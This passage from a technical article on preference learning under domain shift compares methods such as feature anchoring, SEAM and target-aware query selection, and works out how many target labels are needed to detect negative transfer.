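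L_pref is the usual preference loss, here computed from the weak teacher's labels. The two responses in a pair are a and b. The vector h_t(y) is the model's last-layer representation of the t-th token of response y, and h_t^ref(y) is the frozen copy's. Each vector has k entries, n_y is the number of tokens in y, and λ sets the penalty's strength. Anchoring uses no target data. In one representative run it added 14% to the training time, and developers can discard the frozen copy after training.

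In the 24 cross-dataset tests described earlier, anchoring raised accuracy on unseen datasets by 0.9 points on average, with gains of 1.6 points for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness. The gain was larger in best-of-four selection on UltraFeedback, where the Llama model trained on HelpSteer3 picked the best response 48.9% of the time with anchoring and 45.2% without it.

To test whether any limit on training would have the same effect, Le and colleagues tried four alternatives with Llama and HelpSteer3. Early stopping uses accuracy on held-out source data to decide when to end training. Weight interpolation moves the trained weights part of the way (here, a quarter) back to their starting values. A smaller update trains fewer parameters. A parameter-space penalty works like anchoring but penalises changes in the model's weights instead of its features. The table shows gains over the weak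 teacher in percentage points.

| Method | HelpSteer3 (source) | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 1.71 | 1.46 | 4.80 |
| Early stopping | 2.47 | 3.80 | 6.26 |
| Weight interpolation | 1.38 | 4.12 | 5.32 |
| Smaller update | 1.49 | 2.86 | 6.14 |
| Parameter-space penalty | 2.69 | 4.16 | 9.03 |
| Anchoring | 3.57 | 8.19 | 7.93 |

Every alternative improved on plain training for both targets, so part of the benefit comes from changing the model less. With a weaker setting than the one in the table, the parameter-space penalty gave an average target gain of 6.9 points, compared with 8.1 for anchoring and 3.1 for plain training. That is about three quarters of anchoring's improvement over plain training. For Qwen trained on HelpSteer3, however, early stopping, interpolation and the smaller update all lowered accuracy on both targets.

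Anchoring more likely works by keeping the strong model from copying the weak teacher's mistakes than by removing source-specific features. If it removed those features, it should help mainly on the targets, but across all the experiments it raised source accuracy by 1.1 points, slightly more than it raised target accuracy. Anchoring also shrank the part of the transfer gap due to weak labels from 1.15 points to 0.23, which left an anchored model about as accurate on the targets as an ordinary one trained on gold source labels. Training an anchored model on gold labels would help distinguish the two explanations.

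Anchoring preserves useful information. Le and colleagues froze the features of the Llama models trained on HelpSteer3 and fitted a new linear scoring layer to gold HelpSteer3 labels. On Anthropic Helpful, this layer was 60.0% accurate with the anchored features and 55.1% with the ordinary ones. But making the anchoring penalty 100 times stronger, which kept the features closer to the pretrained model's, lowered accuracy on the source and both targets.

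### A failure that anchoring made worse

Anchoring failed most clearly for Qwen trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful. The weak teacher and the plainly trained model were both right on 59.4% of the pairs, but the anchored model was right on only 56.8%, 2.61 points below the teacher. Strengthening the penalty or anchoring the middle layers lowered accuracy further.

Better source labels did not solve the problem either. In the earlier tests, Qwen scored about 13 points lower with gold HelpSteer3 labels than with gold target labels. The main problem therefore seems to be a mismatch between the two datasets, which anchoring can't correct because it uses no information about the target.

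Another method, SEAM, reached 67.6% on the same target. It changes the labels by having the pretrained strong model write reasons based on general principles and the weak model use those reasons to choose the preferred response. This result suggests that Qwen had learned a standard from the HelpSteer3 labels that suited Anthropic Helpful poorly. But SEAM also lowered accuracy on HelpSteer3 to 64.2%, nearly 12 points below the weak teacher, and did badly on several other targets. Without target labels, a developer could not know that SEAM was worth using here.

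### Choosing questions with the target in mind

DIAL and anchoring both work with source labels that have already been collected. A developer who has not yet collected them can choose comparisons that are more useful for the target, using the method in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024).

The learner keeps a range of plausible rewards and narrows it with each answer. A standard method is to ask the question expected to reveal the most about the reward's parameters. But some parameters may make no difference in the target. Suppose a person cares about a robot's noise and where it holds a spoon, but the target robot is equally quiet whatever it does. Questions about noise then reduce uncertainty about the reward without improving the target robot's behaviour.

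Ellis and colleagues instead choose the question Q that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{w,w'}\big[f(R_w, R_{w'})\big]\Big],$$

where q is the person's possible answer, and w and w′ are the parameters of two rewards that would still be plausible after that answer. The function f measures how well the two rewards agree about behaviour in the target. Once all plausible rewards agree there, further questions are unnecessary, even if some parameters remain unknown.

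The researchers tested this on a simulated feeding task. The learner asked for preferences between movements of a Sawyer robot arm, but the reward was meant for a different arm, the Jaco. The learner had to infer where a patient wanted the spoon, and the researchers sampled 20 possible positions. A simulated person answered about 95% of the questions consistently with the true reward. Over 100 runs, three versions of the method, each with a different f, learned rewards that agreed better with the true one on all three measures than the standard method's did.

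Part of the transfer gap can therefore come from poorly chosen questions, even when every answer is sound. The experiment compared two ways of collecting source labels, so it can't show whether either caused negative transfer. The patient also wanted the spoon in the same place whichever robot arm held it. If the Jaco's users had wanted something else, better questions about the Sawyer would only have given a more precise estimate of a preference that didn't apply to the Jaco.

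### What each repair needs from the target

Anchoring needs no target data, and neither do the separate domain specialists that Su and colleagues combine into one reward model. DIAL needs unlabelled target responses. The approach in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) does too, since it trains a policy on labelled source data and unlabelled target text. PEARL, whose reward model is robust to badly matched labels, uses unlabelled robot recordings. Ellis and colleagues need examples of target behaviour before they collect the source labels.

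Other methods use a few target labels. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) includes a small set of comparisons in a model's input, and the model infers the reward from them without retraining. A standard version of the model kept a systematic error however many comparisons it received, but the model adapted successfully when the input also included people's response times.

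| Information from the target | What it can help with | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| None | Damage done by source training | Whether the inputs or the objective changed |
| Unlabelled responses or behaviour | Changed inputs; poorly chosen source questions | Which response target users prefer |
| A few preference labels | A changed objective | Small losses in accuracy |

### How many labels it takes to detect harm

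The invented reward model from earlier has a target accuracy of 58%, compared with 62% for the untuned model. To detect this negative transfer, a developer can run both models on the same labelled target pairs and count the pairs that only one model gets right. If s is the share of such pairs, Δ is the difference in accuracy (here 0.04), and n is the total number of pairs, the standard error of the measured difference is √((s − Δ²)/n).

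For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, Δ has to be about 2.8 standard errors. This gives

$$n \approx \frac{2.8^2\,(s - \Delta^2)}{\Delta^2}.$$

If s, the share of pairs on which exactly one model is right, is 20%, the developer needs 7.84 × 0.1984/0.0016, or about 970 labels. If the models are more alike and s is 10%, about 480 are enough. If their mistakes are unrelated, s is 48% and the number rises to about 2,350. With only 100 labels and an s of 20%, the standard error is 4.5 points, which is larger than the 4-point difference between the models.

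Serious failures are much easier to detect. About 20 labels would usually distinguish a reward model with 20% accuracy from one that guesses. A small sample can therefore reveal a reversed preference, like the chefs' preference for brief answers, but it can't rule out a loss of 4 points.

Correcting a large mismatch may also take fewer labels than measuring a small one. In Hejna and Sadigh's experiment, about 100 target labels were enough to teach a simulated robot to run at a new speed. A developer who trains on some of the target labels has to keep the rest for testing, because a model can fit its training labels without improving on new pairs.
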